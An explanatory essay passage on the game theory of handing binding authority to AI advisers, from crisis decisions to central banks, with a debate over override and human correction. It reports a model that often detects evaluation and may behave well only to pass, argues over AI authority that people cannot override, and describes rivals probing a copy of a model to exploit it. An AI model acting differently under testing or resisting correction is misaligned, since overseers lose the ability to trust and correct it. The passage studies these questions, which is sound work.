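Now suppose the rival wants to seize a disputed island. It gains 4 if the leader's country gives way and loses 6 if the country resists. It thinks the leader is equally likely to do either, so it expects to lose 1 and leaves the island alone. But it knows the cautious adviser would give way, so with the adviser in charge it takes the island, and the leader's country loses 3. The leader's temper had deterred the rival, just as a manager who hated losing customers kept a competitor out of the market.

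| Who decides | Payoff to the leader's country, frightened rival | Payoff to the leader's country, rival that wants the island |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | −5 | 0 |
| The cautious adviser | 0 | −3 |
| The leader, but the adviser can block a first strike | 0 | 0 |

The narrow veto works against both rivals because it restrains the leader only where restraint is useful. But a rule requiring a second official to approve any first strike might do the same without an AI. In a real crisis, the government also may not know which kind of rival it faces or which side struck first.

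The other conditions are even harder to meet. The rival can't inspect the adviser, and a government planning a surprise attack would have a strong reason to claim it had one. The leader could order the people who run the computers to switch the adviser off. And wars produce surprises so large that an inflexible decision could do far more harm than giving in to the temptation it prevents.

Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, describes how traders can put similar pressure on a central bank. If they know it will cut interest rates or lend freely to avoid a financial crisis, they can take so much risk that it has little choice but to do so. He expects AI traders to do this better than people, because they can learn how the bank behaves from its speeches and past decisions, while the bank may not understand how the AI traders behave.

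When an adviser's caution has to be public so that a frightened rival knows what the adviser will do, a rival that wants to exploit the adviser benefits from the same knowledge. If the government used a commercial model, that rival could run thousands of simulated crises on its own copy to find out how far it could go.

Brunnermeier thinks deliberate vagueness will stop working against such opponents, and only genuine randomness within announced limits will remain useful. In the island example, an adviser that randomly resisted slightly more than 40 percent of the time would deter the rival. But if the rival misjudged the odds and landed anyway, the government would have to accept a large chance of war.

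A government may still be drawn to AI because AI can remove people from the decision. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene. Their example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system ("Dead Hand"), which was supposed to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. A cautious adviser would make restraint credible rather than a threat, but like Perimeter it would leave little chance to correct a mistake. Hammond and colleagues also warn that rivals might race to make commitments that turn out to be incompatible.

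### What people can learn about an AI's caution

Rogoff thought people could judge a central banker by their career and past statements. Researchers can give an AI model the same decision many times, which they can't do with a banker. Developers can also make a model more cautious on purpose. OpenAI says it trained its GPT-6 Astra model so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users who may be high risk.

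In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park gave AI models 20 business decisions, each with a cautious option and one that favoured profit or efficiency. In one decision, contamination at a food factory was still within the legal limit but rising, and the company could keep producing or stop to find the cause. Park then added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis, and ran each version 50 times. The table shows how often this pressure changed a model's usual answer from the cautious option to the other one.

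| Model | Cases in which pressure changed the usual answer |
|---|---|
| Llama before its developer trained it to follow instructions and values | 67 percent |
| Llama after this training | 9 percent |
| GPT-5 mini | 25 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 percent |

This is encouraging for anyone who wants an adviser that resists temptation. But Park regards some of the pressure as a good reason to change the decision. In the crisis version, the company was likely to go bankrupt within months unless it cut costs. Steadiness that keeps a manager from taking a reckless risk could also keep the company from saving itself, and the experiment can't distinguish these two effects.

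A model may also behave differently in real use than in testing. Transformer reports that Astra often detects that it is being evaluated, which raises the concern that it behaves well only to pass. Brunnermeier describes how a system can learn the wrong goal without any deception. A trading system trained during decades of falling interest rates might learn to hold long-term bonds, because this was always profitable, and keep holding them when rates rose. A crisis adviser trained on cases in which waiting worked could likewise learn to wait whatever happened.

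Trust in one version also does not carry over to the next. OpenAI describes Astra as better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope, but a later model could be worse. Even if tests caught the problem before release, an organisation that had granted authority to Astra and expected to upgrade it would have to keep Astra or start again with another system.

### Retraining, replacement and effort

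A company that rents its AI may find it easier to bind itself than one that builds its own. *Behavioural feasible set* calls it "stacked delegation" when a company delegates to an AI whose limits the vendor has set. The company can't remove those limits by rewriting its instructions, so the vendor is a little like Ruth with Tom's keys, except that the vendor has its own commercial interests and may change the model without asking.

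The company can also switch vendors. Brunnermeier wants switching to stay easy, so that the failure of one widely used model doesn't disrupt the whole financial system. But easy switching also lets a company that is trying to bind itself effectively override the adviser.

Reliance on AI can also unintentionally make overriding it disruptive. Brunnermeier argues that a "kill switch" for AI traders may be partly an illusion, because turning them off suddenly could leave markets with too few buyers and sellers. Lohmann's override cost protected a banker whom the government had deliberately chosen, but the disruption from unplugging an AI protects it whether or not it is cautious about the right things.

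Aghion and Tirole's other reason for giving up the override, that doing so encourages the agent to work harder, applies only weakly to an AI adviser. Marco tested fewer recipes when Clara could overrule him, because he wanted his own dish on the menu. As Brunnermeier points out, an AI system has no career or profits to worry about and responds to its objective, training and operating limits. A developer who wants it to investigate thoroughly can try to train it to do so regardless of who makes the final decision.

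The people around the AI still behave differently depending on who has authority. Clara did less research once she couldn't impose the result, and a manager who can't reverse an AI's decisions has less reason to study them. After a few years, the manager may no longer be able to judge whether the AI still deserves its authority. Brunnermeier compares this loss of skill to the effect of satellite navigation on people's ability to find their way.

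### Influence without formal power

An adviser with no right to decide may still have real authority if it chooses which options the principal sees. Schrage describes a finance chief clearing 17 AI recommendations after midnight. Someone who changes only one of the 17 accepts about 94 percent of them. That rate could mean that an expert trusts a good system, or that a tired person has stopped paying attention.

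How an AI ranks priorities can reflect choices its developer made. Park asked the two versions of Llama to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in decisions such as how to cut costs. After the additional training, the share of answers that put shareholders first fell from 69 to 28 percent, and the share that put customers first rose from 8 to 42 percent. A manager who saw only the later rankings might take them for neutral analysis.

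Requiring a person to approve each decision doesn't necessarily give that person control. Brunnermeier notes that people asked to approve too many decisions start approving everything, while asking for too few approvals leaves the AI unchecked. If the approvers can't understand the AI's reasons, they take on legal responsibility without gaining control.

This kind of influence is a poor substitute for a commitment, because it affects a principal who is tired or undecided more than one who already knows what it wants to do. A leader determined to escalate doesn't need an adviser to list the options, and a rival who knows this will not be reassured by an adviser that the leader can ignore.

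### The dispute over binding authority

Critics of binding AI authority question whether people should give up the power to overrule an AI, even if they would gain by it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a future AI far more capable than the people it governs. A legislature can delegate to a central bank because it can monitor the bank, judge its results and revoke its powers. All three become difficult with an AI that understands the legislature much better than the legislature understands it, and they tend to fail together because each depends on people's ability to oversee the system.

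Rost also draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are not free if someone has unchecked power over them, even if that person treats them well. On this view, a perfectly benevolent AI would still dominate the people it governed. Being right more often doesn't give it the right to rule either. Rost therefore requires that identifiable human institutions be able to correct the system or shut it down using abilities they already have.

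Rost's argument is about a superintelligent system, not present-day advisers. A defender of binding authority can accept much of it but deny that it applies to Ben, who chose his adviser himself for one narrow purpose. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. This supports the defence, since Ben has reason to save and can see at the end of the year whether he did.

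A defender can also argue that human control may be less safe than critics suppose. Hammond and colleagues describe how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane in Iraq in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. A critic could answer that the case shows the need for better-trained operators, and that without an override nobody could have saved the plane.

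Brunnermeier suggests making AI safer by designing it to treat its stated objective as incomplete, which gives it a reason to defer to people, as in the off-switch game. This helps when people know something the AI doesn't, but it would conflict with a binding grant. An adviser that deferred to Ben's latest instruction would give way just when he had wanted it to resist. To resist, it would have to treat what he said when he set the limit as better evidence of what he wants, and sometimes it would be wrong.

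The two sides disagree less if the authority is temporary. Rogoff's central bank needs protection only for about as long as wage agreements last, and a month's delay would outlast most of Ben's impulses. Ben could still dismiss the adviser afterwards, so the human correction that Rost demands would be unavailable only for that month. An adviser that can only refuse Ben's purchases could do limited harm in that time, provided he had another way to pay for an emergency, but one that could stop a government from defending itself for a month might do irreversible harm.
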